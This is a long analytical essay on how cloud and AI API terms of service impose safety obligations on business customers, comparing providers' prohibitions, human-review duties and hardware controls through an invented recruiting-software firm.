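# Safety obligations in cloud and API terms of service, and how far they govern AI

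## The contracts behind AI services and what it means to say they govern

Most businesses that build products on an AI model do not own the model. They buy access to it over the internet under the seller's terms of service, a standard contract that most buyers accept as written. Many of the clauses deal with commercial matters such as price, payment and confidentiality. Others forbid certain uses of the model, require safeguards for certain others, and settle who loses access or pays when something goes wrong. These safety obligations bind businesses in many countries, often where no AI statute applies, so people often describe them as de facto governance. In *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Andrews makes a modest version of this claim, that terms of service can be a keystone of one institution's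 approach to AI. The larger claim is that the contracts govern how people use AI in general. Testing it requires some familiarity with the contracts.

### The parties and their documents

A model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains a model and sets the rules for its use. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, sells access to models on its computing platform, either its own or other developers'. The provider is whichever of these companies is the seller under a given contract. The customer is the business that buys access and uses it to build a product. The customer's software usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that carries requests to the model and returns its output. End users are the people who use the customer's product.

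The example from here on is an invented firm that makes recruiting software, pays $60,000 a year for access to a model, and uses the model to rank job applicants for employers. The firm is the customer, and the employers' recruiters who read the rankings are end users. The applicants' status is less clear. OpenAI's services agreement dated May 2025 counts anyone who uses the customer's application as an end user, which might include an applicant who fills out a form on the firm's site. An applicant whose résumé a recruiter uploads has no role under the contract, although the ranking matters more to that person than to anyone else.

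The rules for this firm are spread across several documents. The master agreement sets general terms, such as payment, termination, liability and disputes. Service-specific terms add rules for particular products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, require customers who create synthetic voices from text prompts to disclose that an AI generated the speech. The acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses and sometimes required safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires extra precautions for uses it classes as high-risk, which include the recruiting firm's screening and ranking of job candidates. Laws on AI have their own lists of high-risk uses, which may differ from Anthropic's.

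The last kind of document, the technical documentation, has contractual force even though it looks like an instruction manual. OpenAI requires customers to use its APIs only in accordance with the documentation and to ensure that their end users do the same. The documentation also binds OpenAI, which warranted in the 2025 agreement that its services would conform to it in all material respects.

### How one click brings the documents in

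If an engineer at the recruiting firm opens an AWS account, the AWS (2026) customer agreement takes effect when the engineer clicks "I Accept" or first uses a service, whichever comes first. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise take effect on electronic consent or first access. Both companies require the person who accepts to have authority to bind the firm, but neither requires anyone to have read the terms. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in such contracts, counts 215 sentences in OpenAI's current master agreement, excluding the documents it refers to.

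Those other documents become part of the contract through a clause that names them, which is called incorporation by reference. Anthropic incorporates its usage policy, list of supported countries, service-specific terms and data processing addendum this way. The duty to have a qualified person review the ranking of an applicant is therefore as contractually binding as the duty to pay the bill. Google Cloud gives customers links to its incorporated documents and calls them "URL Terms".

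The text behind a link can change, so the wording of the clause that incorporates it matters. AWS defines its acceptable use policy as the page at a given address, as AWS may update it from time to time, so the customer agrees in advance to later versions. OpenAI's 2025 agreement instead tied each customer to the policies in force on the most recent of three dates (the agreement, the latest order form, or the renewal), but OpenAI kept a separate power to issue updates. Its earlier contract, the *Business Terms*, was looser still and included "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing".

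Two of these documents may contradict each other, and providers have different rules for which one prevails. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, differs from OpenAI at the first step, which is how the order form ranks against the other documents. The order form records what a particular customer is buying and usually contains any negotiated terms.

| Provider | Which document prevails in a conflict |
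|---|---|
| OpenAI | Order form, then service-specific terms, then master agreement, then policies |
| AWS | Service terms, then customer agreement, then the other policies, including acceptable use |
| xAI | Master agreement over order form, unless the parties expressly state otherwise |
| Anthropic | No ranking clause |

The OpenAI ranking comes from the 2025 agreement, which a newer one replaced on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The ranking appears to have lasted, since OpenAI uses the same order in its 2026 version for US government buyers.

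At both OpenAI and AWS, the acceptable use policy ranks last among the contract documents. This matters only where the policy conflicts with another document. If the master agreement doesn't mention ranking job applicants, a policy rule on the subject applies in full. But a customer with bargaining power can negotiate an exception, though a firm that spends $60,000 a year is unlikely to get one. If OpenAI agrees to write a looser rule into a company's order form, that rule outranks the public policy, and outsiders will not see it.

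Anthropic doesn't specify which of its terms take priority, so an arbitrator would have to resolve any contradiction between them. Under another clause, neither party counts as the drafter. This prevents the customer from relying on the common practice of reading an unclear standard term against the party that wrote it.

End users pose a different problem, since a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. An employer's recruiter who types a query into the ranking tool has agreed to nothing with the model developer. Anthropic nonetheless applies its usage policy to anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of other companies' products and customers who reach its Claude models through cloud hosts, a route that has its own chain of contracts. The policy has practical force because the customer is responsible for its end users. AWS treats any action that the customer permits,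 assists or facilitates as the customer's own, and requires the customer to cut off an end user immediately on learning of a violation. In practice, the provider holds the recruiting firm to account, and the firm has to control the recruiters.

### Private ordering, from networks to models

Legal scholars call this kind of rule-making private ordering, in which private parties use contracts and policies to make rules that a legislature or agency might have made by public law. The state still has a role, because courts enforce contracts and can refuse to. A well-known example is the diamond trade, where dealers settle disputes under the bylaws of their own exchanges. The comparison with AI terms is imperfect because the dealers' own association makes their rules, whereas the provider of an AI service writes the terms and the customer can only accept or reject them.

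Such rules can apply across many countries. AWS contracts through 16 local companies, from Luxembourg to Jakarta, and all of them use the same customer agreement and acceptable use policy. Local law still varies, and the agreement contains special terms for several countries, but few legislatures could issue the same text to businesses in that many places on the same day.

Acceptable use policies are older than the commercial internet. In the early 1990s the US National Science Foundation opened its backbone network to research and education, and its policy barred most commercial traffic. Internet service providers later used similar policies against spam and hacking. Packaged software also came with terms of use. Megan Ma of Stanford, whom Andrews quotes, recalls that tearing the shrink wrap on a box of software originally meant agreeing to how the buyer would use it, and that the practice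 became something "we just don't even think about". Cloud hosts adopted both practices, and their terms occasionally drew public attention. In December 2010 AWS cited its terms of service when it stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which had begun to publish leaked US diplomatic cables.

These older policies consisted mostly of prohibitions. Contracts for AI models kept the prohibitions and also required customers to take certain actions. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, an early example, limited the service to registered and approved businesses and required meaningful human oversight where appropriate. Microsoft later merged this and other codes into one for all customers of its AI services, saying it aimed to align better with emerging regulation such as the EU AI Act. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft extended the code in June 2026 to every model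 that customers deploy through Foundry, its platform for running models.

Anthropic's rules show how such duties can change. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had a separate set of requirements for high-risk uses. When Anthropic revised the policy in August 2025, it described these as requirements for "consumer-facing" uses, which may well have excluded a tool that a recruiting firm sells to employers. The current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, and its high-risk requirements apply to anyone who uses the model for a listed kind of recommendation. Without any change to its product or any new legislation, the firm could thus acquire a duty to have a person review each ranking and to tell applicants about the AI.

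### Five conditions for governing

Terms of service can govern how customers use AI even if providers write them to protect themselves, because a company may protect itself by changing how its customers behave. A sceptic might reply that a rule against misuse mainly serves to establish, after something has gone wrong, that the customer was at fault. The contracts lend this some support. Anthropic, for example, obliges the customer to defend it against third-party claims that relate to use in violation of its usage policy. Whether the terms govern therefore depends on their effect, which can be assessed by checking five conditions against the evidence.

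If any of the first four (coverage, reach, detection and consequence) fails for a given misuse, the terms do not govern that misuse, however strong the others are. The result can also differ between uses, so the same contract might restrain a spammer but do nothing about a careless employer.

Coverage means that the terms address the conduct that matters. A long list of prohibitions is weak evidence of coverage, because developers differ in how many uses they restrict and some restrictions protect only the seller, such as Anthropic's ban on using its service to build a competing product. Coverage is weaker if the terms omit serious harms, are too vague for a customer to apply, or divide duties too unevenly. The use policies regulate what customers do with a model but contain little about how the developer trains and tests it, and AWS and Anthropic both supply their services "as is". If the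 most serious risks arise in development, customer contracts place most of the duties on the wrong party.

A rule must also have reach, meaning that it binds whoever acts. The recruiting firm has accepted the terms, and through it the provider has some control over the employers. Reach would be in doubt if people used a model under no contract with its developer, if duties were lost as access passed from one company to the next, or if important customers obtained different rules. Anthropic, for example, openly reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. A provider's terms also govern little beyond its own service if a customer it refuses can easily buy a comparable model elsewhere on looser terms.

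Providers can detect some breaches more easily than others. A request for help with a weapon appears in the text that reaches the model. That text doesn't show whether a qualified person reviewed a ranking before an employer rejected someone, because any such review takes place in the employer's office. Contracts also differ in how much they let the provider look. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it to use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. AWS's general customer agreement permits access to content only where necessary to maintain or provide the services or to comply with the law. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with its reasonable requests for information about their use. A rule would fail the detection condition if providers seldom discovered breaches of it, or learned of them only through a journalist or a plaintiff.

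Consequence requires that a breach carry a penalty. For the recruiting firm, losing access could halt its whole product, a far heavier sanction than the $60,000 fee suggests. But the contracts generally give the provider a right to act, not a duty. Anthropic "may" warn, limit, suspend or terminate, and under the AWS agreement, failure to enforce a provision does not waive the right to enforce it later. It would count against this condition if providers almost never imposed sanctions, if customers could evade them by opening a new account, or if the harm fell mainly on innocent end users.

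Accountability is a separate condition from those in the chain. Terms could change behaviour effectively without it, but the result would be closer to one company's control over its customers than to governance. To meet the condition, the rule-maker must be stable enough for people to plan around its rules, and answerable to someone for how it writes and applies them. Frequent changes without notice, private exceptions and cut-offs with no means of appeal would all count against it. SAMexpert describes the June 2026 revision of Microsoft's product terms as the third consecutive monthly rewrite of its licensing terms for AI services, with several changes unannounced. Accountability to the people the rules protect also matters. OpenAI and AWS both exclude rights for third parties, with a narrow exception at AWS for indemnities, so a rejected applicant who learns that nobody reviewed the ranking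 cannot rely on the contract to complain.

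## What customers are forbidden to do

Coverage, the first of the five conditions, depends largely on the acceptable use policy. Some of its prohibitions concern the content the model produces. Others concern the customer's purpose, such as making weapons, surveilling people or running a deceptive campaign. The rest restrict who may use the service or forbid using it to build a rival.

Content is the simplest thing to prohibit because a breach is visible in the output. Anthropic, for example, bans sexually explicit content, and a moderator can usually tell from a transcript whether a chat is erotic.

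A customer's purpose is harder to see. Code that probes a network for weaknesses can be identical whether the customer owns the network or plans to break into it. Anthropic therefore bans discovering vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, but exempts security research on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. The code doesn't show whether the customer has that permission. Similarly, a summary of a job applicant's public posts is harmless as text, but it may be part of a surveillance operation.

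Restrictions on access and competition apply even when the use does no harm. Anthropic forbids customers to give anyone access, including end users, in violation of its supported regions policy. If the recruiting firm gives a login to an employer's office in an unsupported country, the firm breaks this rule no matter how carefully the office treats its applicants.

### Tracking a person without consent

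Suppose the recruiting firm adds a feature that follows applicants' public social media posts for a year without asking them and alerts employers to anything notable. The feature's legality depends on the country, and providers differ on whether their contracts allow it.

Anthropic's policy bans tracking people without their consent, including their online activities and associations, whether the customer monitors them live or analyses data it already holds. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct bans "persistent tracking" using any personal data unless the person has validly consented. An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* also banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google rewrote the policy in December 2024 but, according to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, introduced no new policies and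 left enforcement unchanged, so the ban presumably still applies.

The answer is less certain under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). OpenAI bans customers from monitoring or profiling individuals' "private or sensitive information" without authorisation, but public posts may not count as private or sensitive. A separate clause bans evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal traits. The feature would probably violate that clause if it scored applicants, but a simple alert might not. AWS's responsible AI policy (2025) prohibits only "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification", so the firm may run the feature wherever it is legal.

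The difference between a consent rule and a lawfulness rule matters most in countries with weak privacy law, where a consent rule gives the applicant some protection, at least on paper, and a lawfulness rule adds nothing to what the state already provides.

Rules that require consent can also forbid valuable tracking, such as a reporter following a minister's flights without asking. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance section, but only if it isn't used for the purposes the section prohibits, which include tracking a person without consent. Read literally, the exemption doesn't cover the reporter, who has to guess how Anthropic would apply it. Microsoft's rules on face recognition are easier to follow. They forbid its use by or for state and local police departments in the United States, and forbid police anywhere from using it in real time on mobile cameras to identify people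 in uncontrolled settings.

### Weapons work

The providers differ even more on weapons. A start-up with a government licence might want a model to help write software for dropping explosives from a commercial drone, with a human operator deciding when to release them. Anthropic prohibits this work at every stage, from design to fire control. OpenAI prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", although it may approve exceptions for particular partners. Both companies have separate arrangements for some government customers.

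AWS prohibits the use of its AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control". The start-up complies because its operator makes the decision. The rule covers fully autonomous weapons, but it doesn't restrict the use of AI for design, testing or targeting as long as a person approves the lethal act. AWS doesn't define authorisation, so it is unclear whether one approval at the start of a mission would be enough.

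Microsoft's code doesn't name weapons, but it bans using the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". The start-up would have to consider this ban because explosives can inflict such harm. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates violent extremism or illegal activity, and a licensed manufacturer could reasonably conclude that neither ban applies to it.

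| Provider | Tracking without consent | Weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned, including analysis of stored data | Banned from design to operation |
| OpenAI | Banned for private or sensitive information | Banned, with exceptions for approved partners |
| Google | Banned in the earlier text, presumably still | Probably only if illegal or extremist |
| Microsoft | Persistent tracking banned | Not named, but a general ban on harm may apply |
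| AWS | Banned only if unlawful | Banned only for lethal functions without human authorisation or control |

A customer can therefore choose its rules to some extent by choosing its provider. It has less choice than the table suggests, because Anthropic's policy also binds customers who use its models through AWS. But the start-up could pick another model on AWS.

### A count of prohibitions in 2024

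Earlier policies also differed in this way. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to their own products. Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use that at least one prohibited, which produced 127 categories. Klyman then marked which categories each developer's policy explicitly mentioned, counting only nearly identical language. The data dates from April 2024 and does not include Microsoft's code.

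Anthropic's policy had the most categories, with 69. OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere had 46 each. The shortest policy, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates, had six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each in 26 policies. Weapons and surveillance were each in only seven.

Agreement between the policies was weak. Klyman measured it as the share of the 127 categories that two developers either both prohibited or both left out. This share was below 0.6 between Anthropic and each of six other developers whose models AWS distributed, including Meta. Two randomly chosen lists as long as Anthropic's and Meta's would score about 0.49.

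Part of the gap exists because Meta named only 44 categories. But an agreement share below 0.6 means that the two policies differed on at least 51 categories, so Meta prohibited at least 13 things that Anthropic's list, the longest, did not name. The measure also counts two policies as agreeing on a category when neither names it, which is why three developers with short policies, TII, Reka and Together, scored as very similar.

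These counts are a poor guide to strictness. All 30 policies banned content that violates the law, so a developer with six categories still prohibited far more than six things. That general ban already covered child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere, whereas most misinformation is legal and a developer that wanted to ban it had to say so. This could explain why more policies named misinformation than child sexual abuse material (26 against 21). Klyman took the gap as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be true, but the legal difference weakens the inference.

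Some of the gaps that Klyman found have since closed. In 2024 only four developers explicitly banned content that promotes eating disorders. Anthropic and OpenAI were not among them, but both ban it now. Both companies were among the nine developers that restricted political content in 2024. OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying, but Anthropic has dropped most of its restrictions. The division over weapons looks much the same as in 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had a clause on them and Google did not, although OpenAI had reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" that January.

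### What Anthropic changed in November 2026

Klyman's count of 69 categories came from Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). Anthropic has replaced that policy four times, and the latest version expands the list of prohibitions in one place and shortens it in another. Most of the changes clarify existing rules, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), but others go beyond clarification.

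The largest addition is a section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The old policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section applies to both political and commercial deception, including fake reviews, concealed sponsorship, and networks of supposedly independent sites that share a hidden owner. It also covers companies that build or sell tools for such campaigns. One clause prohibits planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts this among the biggest changes for marketers and publishers. A marketing agency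 that creates ten "independent" review sites to influence chatbots' recommendations would now violate an explicit rule.

Anthropic's rules on elections have become narrower. In June 2024 it banned customers from promoting any candidate, party or issue, and from lobbying officials. The current policy contains neither ban. It also drops a rule from the 2025 version that, as Rijo points out, prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The remaining rules mainly cover deception and disruption, such as fake endorsements, false information about voting procedures, and automated calls that hide their artificial origin. A campaign may now use Claude to write a different message for every voter in its database, provided it is honest about the messages' content and source.

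There is a reasonable case for this change, because persuading voters is a normal part of democracy and a total ban would exclude honest campaigns along with dishonest ones. But it removes a restriction that the law in many places doesn't impose. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating the company's election rules appeared in about one conversation in 50,000. That doesn't settle whether removing the restriction matters, because the figure comes from the consumer app, and a company that sells targeting software to campaigns would use the API.

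The revision mostly made existing rules on weapons explicit. The 2025 text, as ConductAtlas records it, banned designing or modifying weapons and developing "weaponization and delivery processes". A company that mounted another company's grenade launcher on a farm drone might have argued that it had not designed a weapon. The new text prohibits integrating weapons onto drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform, and it names retrofitted hardware and software for targeting and fire control. Misuse probably prompted the change, since Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven areas where the company had disrupted malicious use over the preceding months.

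Clarifications like this have practical effects even if they prohibit nothing new. Cornelißen (2026) warns German product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that once a rule is explicit, a client or their company's legal department can hold them to it. An engineer at the drone company no longer needs a lawyer to interpret "delivery processes".

The addition that attracted the headlines forbids customers from sustained and needless cruelty toward the models. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reported it alongside the election changes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the rule covers extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, but not ordinary frustration, pushback or research on models. Anthropic adopted it while examining whether AI systems could have interests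 that deserve moral consideration. Here a private company is regulating conduct that legislatures have barely considered. Cornelißen considers the rule the least important part of the revision for teams that build products on Claude.

Overall, the policy has moved away from excluding lines of business. The 2024 version named payday loans and multi-level marketing, while the current one prohibits predatory lending and pyramid schemes, which are abusive forms of the same businesses. Anthropic now says that its rules do not categorically exclude any industry, but they still prohibit the main products of arms manufacturers and pornography sites.

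### Clauses that protect the provider

Most developers restrict how customers can use their models to build competing ones. In Klyman's sample, six of the 30 developers prohibited customers from training a model on outputs, and another 16 prohibited building a competing service, which has much the same effect. Google's terms also ban training third-party models with AI output, according to ConductAtlas.

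OpenAI expanded its ban on using its models to develop competing ones in a revision that took effect on 20 November 2026. It justified the change on safety grounds, arguing that training another model on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards that should accompany them. Customers also may not use OpenAI's models to write training tasks, grade or rank another model's responses, or filter its training data if the resulting model is intended as an alternative to OpenAI's models or services. The restriction applies even if someone else trains that model.

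The safety argument has some substance, because a model trained on another's answers may acquire its skill in chemistry without its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic treats such training, known as distillation, as a form of misuse alongside cyberattacks and biological threats. But the commercial explanation fits OpenAI's clause better, because the clause applies only to models that compete with OpenAI's. A rule aimed at safety would cover any capable model without safeguards and allow competitors whose safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's ban covers training any AI model without its authorisation, which fits the safety argument more closely, though Anthropic alone decides whom to authorise.

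The clause could be costly for the recruiting firm. After a year of paying for rankings, the firm might want to train a small model on them and stop buying access. It would need permission under Anthropic's policy. Under OpenAI's, it would have to work out whether a model that replaces its own purchases counts as a "substitute" and whether an exception in OpenAI's services agreement applies, though neither question concerns the safety of job applicants.

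Rules against testing are harder to classify. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. These clauses help against attackers, but they also let the provider control who may look for faults in its product. Research that Klyman cites found that none of seven major developers offered researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work. The clauses reduce safety if they deter outsiders from finding dangerous behaviour.

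Regional restrictions, by contrast, cost the provider sales, so a simple commercial motive does not explain them well. They are limited as safety rules because they sort customers by location, which is a poor indicator of what a particular customer intends to do.

### How much the lists add to the law

More than 40 of the 127 categories in Klyman's study, or about a third, relate to content that may be illegal anyway, such as fraud, malware, defamation and child sexual abuse material. For these, the policy adds little to what the law already prohibits, but it lets the provider close an account without waiting for a prosecutor. Two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, also prohibited content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state, in wording that Klyman traces to Chinese regulations. A customer abroad who accepts those terms is bound by contract to a speech restriction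 that may not exist in their own country's law.

The lists matter more where the law doesn't address a use or varies between countries, because the contract then sets a standard that the customer would not otherwise have to meet. OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU has a similar ban, but many other countries do not. Microsoft prohibits simulating a politician's voice or image even with the politician's consent, which is stricter than most laws on deepfakes. Anthropic's rules on weapons also cover government-licensed work.

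A ban on illegal activity protects people only from what the law prohibits. In a June 2026 reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said that its ban on facilitating illegal activity covered war crimes, torture and mass domestic surveillance. International law prohibits torture everywhere, but a government can pass a statute authorising mass surveillance, and the ban would then no longer cover it. OpenAI has since strengthened the rule, and its current policy refers separately to principles that prohibit using its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

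Defenders of general clauses reply that no list can anticipate every harm. Nobody drafting a policy in 2022 would have thought to prohibit networks of websites designed to mislead chatbots. A ban on anything that harms people or breaks the law covers new forms of misuse as soon as they appear. Klyman makes the related point that linking a policy to laws that may change makes it more comprehensive. Microsoft's ban on harm "in any manner" is the broadest of the five providers' clauses.

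The clause's breadth also makes it hard to tell what is forbidden. An applicant whom the recruiting tool ranks last may lose a job, which is a harm to an individual, yet Microsoft presumably doesn't mean to prohibit all recruitment software. The firm can't tell from the clause which rankings are acceptable, and Microsoft decides at its sole discretion whether a customer has violated the code. Klyman gives an example from Meta's licence for Llama 2, which prohibited use related to the operation of heavy machinery where there was a risk of bodily harm, but didn't define heavy machinery. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot might have been in breach. This uncertainty would lead cautious companies to drop such projects but wouldn't stop others.

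General clauses let a provider stop an abuse it did not foresee, but they give customers little guidance beforehand. Anthropic combines broad headings, such as "Do Not Compromise Privacy or Identity Rights", with specific examples. Each list of examples begins with "This includes", so it is open-ended but still shows roughly what is prohibited. This seems the better design if the company keeps adding examples as new cases arise, as it did with armed drones.

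Even a well-drafted list of prohibitions leaves a large gap for careless use, because prohibitions deal mainly with people who intend some harm or at least know what they are doing. An employer who turns away good applicants because of poor AI rankings has no forbidden purpose and, unless the errors amount to discrimination, produces no forbidden content. To cover careless use, the provider has to tell customers what to do, and some providers write such duties as bans. OpenAI, for instance, forbids automating high-stakes actions in employment "without human review".

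## What customers are required to do

A duty such as providing human review sets conditions on how a lawful business runs a project it is free to pursue. Most safety regulation works the same way. An airline, for example, may fly only with a licensed crew and an airworthy aircraft. Such duties work only if customers understand them and can carry them out.

### Advice and decisions about people

Anthropic places unusually detailed duties on customers whose products advise people or help make decisions about them. These duties apply to any "High-risk AI Recommendation", meaning a recommendation in one of eleven areas.

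| Area | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising a person on their rights, preparing documents for them to sign |
| Medical | Diagnosis, choice of treatment, interpreting a person's test results |
| Finance | Personalised investment or tax advice |
| Credit | Approving, denying or pricing a loan |
| Insurance | Underwriting, pricing, deciding claims |
| Housing | Ranking rental applications, starting an eviction |
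| Employment | Ranking or rejecting candidates, setting shifts or pay, dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, grading exams that decide graduation or a licence |
| Healthcare access | Priority on a waiting list, eligibility for a treatment |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for a benefit and its amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Immigration status, the outcome of a civil case |

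Policing and criminal justice are missing from the list because Anthropic bans using its models to make decisions in those areas, even with human review. Rijo points out that Anthropic has now removed journalism from the list. Publishers of automatically generated content previously needed a human reviewer and had to disclose the use of AI.

For anything on the list, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before the customer delivers it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. Anthropic counts people as qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. A physician would have to check a diagnosis, but an experienced recruiter could check a ranking of job candidates without a licence. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, which rules out a junior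 employee who can only click "confirm". The reviewer remains responsible for whether the result is accurate and appropriate.

The customer must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI was involved, but doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. The policy sets no deadline, so a line in a rejection email might be enough. An applicant who first learns about the AI from that email can't object before the decision, and the policy provides no right to an explanation or an appeal. A separate rule requires chatbots that talk to the public, on any subject, to disclose that they are AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

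Anthropic doesn't require a reviewer for work that supports a recommendation but doesn't amount to one. The model may explain what a law says or how a treatment works without review, as long as it doesn't apply the explanation to someone's own circumstances. It may also carry out a decision that a person has already made, or apply a fixed rule that involves no judgement about the individual. For example, if a job requires a driving licence, a recruiting tool may reject every applicant who ticks the box for not having one.

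Internal summaries and analysis are exempt too, which leaves a gap. The recruiting firm could replace its ranking with a paragraph on each applicant, emphasising some applicants' strengths and others' weaknesses. Recruiters might rely on these paragraphs just as heavily, but the firm could argue that the model had made no recommendation.

The last exception, where the law permits, waives Anthropic's review requirement for four kinds of decision that wholly favour the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. An insurer may pay a $900 claim automatically but needs a reviewer if it pays only $700 of it, because a reduced amount doesn't count as wholly favourable. This is presumably because a mistaken payment costs the insurer money, while a mistaken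 refusal hurts the patient. Anthropic has no such exception for hiring or lending, which makes sense because offering one applicant a job means rejecting the others, and approving a loan can leave someone with a debt they can't repay.

### What the recruiting firm has had to do, version by version

Anthropic once banned automated decisions about a person's employability. In June 2024 it listed résumé screening as a high-risk use that was allowed with safeguards. The August 2025 revision, which limited the safeguards to "consumer-facing" uses, seemed to release firms that screen résumés from them, since Anthropic explained that the requirements were "not for business to business interactions".

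The 2025 clause was worded less clearly. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* quotes it as requiring review of "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers". A ranking directly affects applicants, so a strict reader could have applied the clause to the firm. But if the firm had relied on Anthropic's own explanation, it would have had a good defense against any complaint.

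| Version | Does ranking for employers count? | Who must review it | Who must learn about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Yes | A qualified professional in the field | The firm's customers or end users |
| September 2025 | Apparently not | If it counts, a qualified professional in the field | Only people who see the output directly |
| November 2026 | Yes | A person able to evaluate the ranking and free to change it | The applicant |

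The right-hand column shows the largest change for applicants. In 2024 the firm could comply by telling the employers and their recruiters about the AI, which they presumably knew about already because they had bought the tool. Only the current version clearly requires someone to tell the applicant.

According to Cornelißen, Anthropic says it has not changed the duties, only stated more precisely what triggers them. That is roughly right for an app that gives tax advice to consumers, which had to provide review and disclosure before and still does. But the trigger determines whether the recruiting firm has these duties at all.

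The firm can't perform these two duties alone, because the employers' recruiters make the decisions and write to the applicants. It would have to put both duties into its contracts with employers. It could also build them into the product, for instance by adding a notice to the application form and preventing recruiters from rejecting anyone whose file they haven't opened.

Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully", so it is unclear how much review this requires. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the 20 résumés ranked highest. The other 480 applicants are rejected without anyone reading their files. Anthropic lists rejecting candidates as well as ranking them, so on a strict reading a person must review every rejection. At three minutes each, that takes 24 hours, which removes much of the reason to buy the tool. On a looser reading, the ranking is a single recommendation,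 and the recruiter could check it as a whole, perhaps with a sample of the lowest-ranked résumés. The firm has to choose between these readings, and a competitor that chooses the looser one can sell a tool that saves employers more time.

### Machines that a model controls

The 2026 revision also introduced duties for hardware, which Anthropic describes as controls for when Claude autonomously takes physical actions. They apply when a machine acts on the model's output without a person's approval and could injure someone. Anthropic lists six kinds of action:

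- moving through space where people may be present
- applying force that could cause injury
- controlling hazardous energy or materials
- acting on the human body, as an infusion pump does
- controlling safety systems such as alarms and emergency shutoffs
- running industrial processes where a fault could hurt workers or the public

For all six, a qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic's service fails. The equipment itself or a separate controller must enforce any safety limits, such as those on speed, force or dose, independently of the model's output.

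A warehouse robot arm might stack boxes on Claude's commands. If Claude misreads a camera image and commands a fast swing toward a worker, the controller still keeps the arm within its speed limit. Instructing Claude to move the arm slowly would not satisfy the rule, because Claude might not comply.

This duty is easier to carry out than reviewing a ranking. The customer doesn't have to understand the model or judge its reasoning, because the controller works the same way whether the model is right or wrong. An engineer can also easily test compliance by unplugging the network cable and seeing whether the arm stops.

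The rule still lets the customer choose the limits and decide how many machines one person may supervise. A single operator with 40 delivery robots on a screen might be able to stop any of them but would probably not notice in time which one needed stopping. Anthropic exempts household devices that can cause discomfort or inconvenience at worst, as well as plans and commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. Laws on machinery, vehicles and medical devices continue to apply.

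### Oversight at Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI

Under its April 2025 code of conduct, Microsoft imposes the same duties on customers for every application they build with its AI services, even a recipe app. Customers must put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, disclose what AI has generated, test continuously and keep the application under appropriate human oversight. They must also detect fraudulent users, give people a way to report problems, and protect access with strong authentication. Authentication matters for safety because someone with stolen credentials can use the model under a customer's name. Microsoft's older Azure OpenAI code required similar measures only "as appropriate for the application and circumstances".

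Microsoft requires appropriate human oversight of decisions made by any application that may have a consequential impact on someone's job opportunities, finances or rights. AWS requires customers to evaluate the risks of using its services for consequential decisions, including hiring and dismissal, and to implement appropriate oversight, testing and other safeguards.

The word "appropriate" lets the same rule fit a bank and a school, but it gives the recruiting firm little guidance. Auditing a sample of rankings each month might or might not satisfy Microsoft. Anthropic's rule specifies who must review the ranking, when, and with what authority. It is more rigid, but an engineer can design a product to meet it, and a breach is easier to prove.

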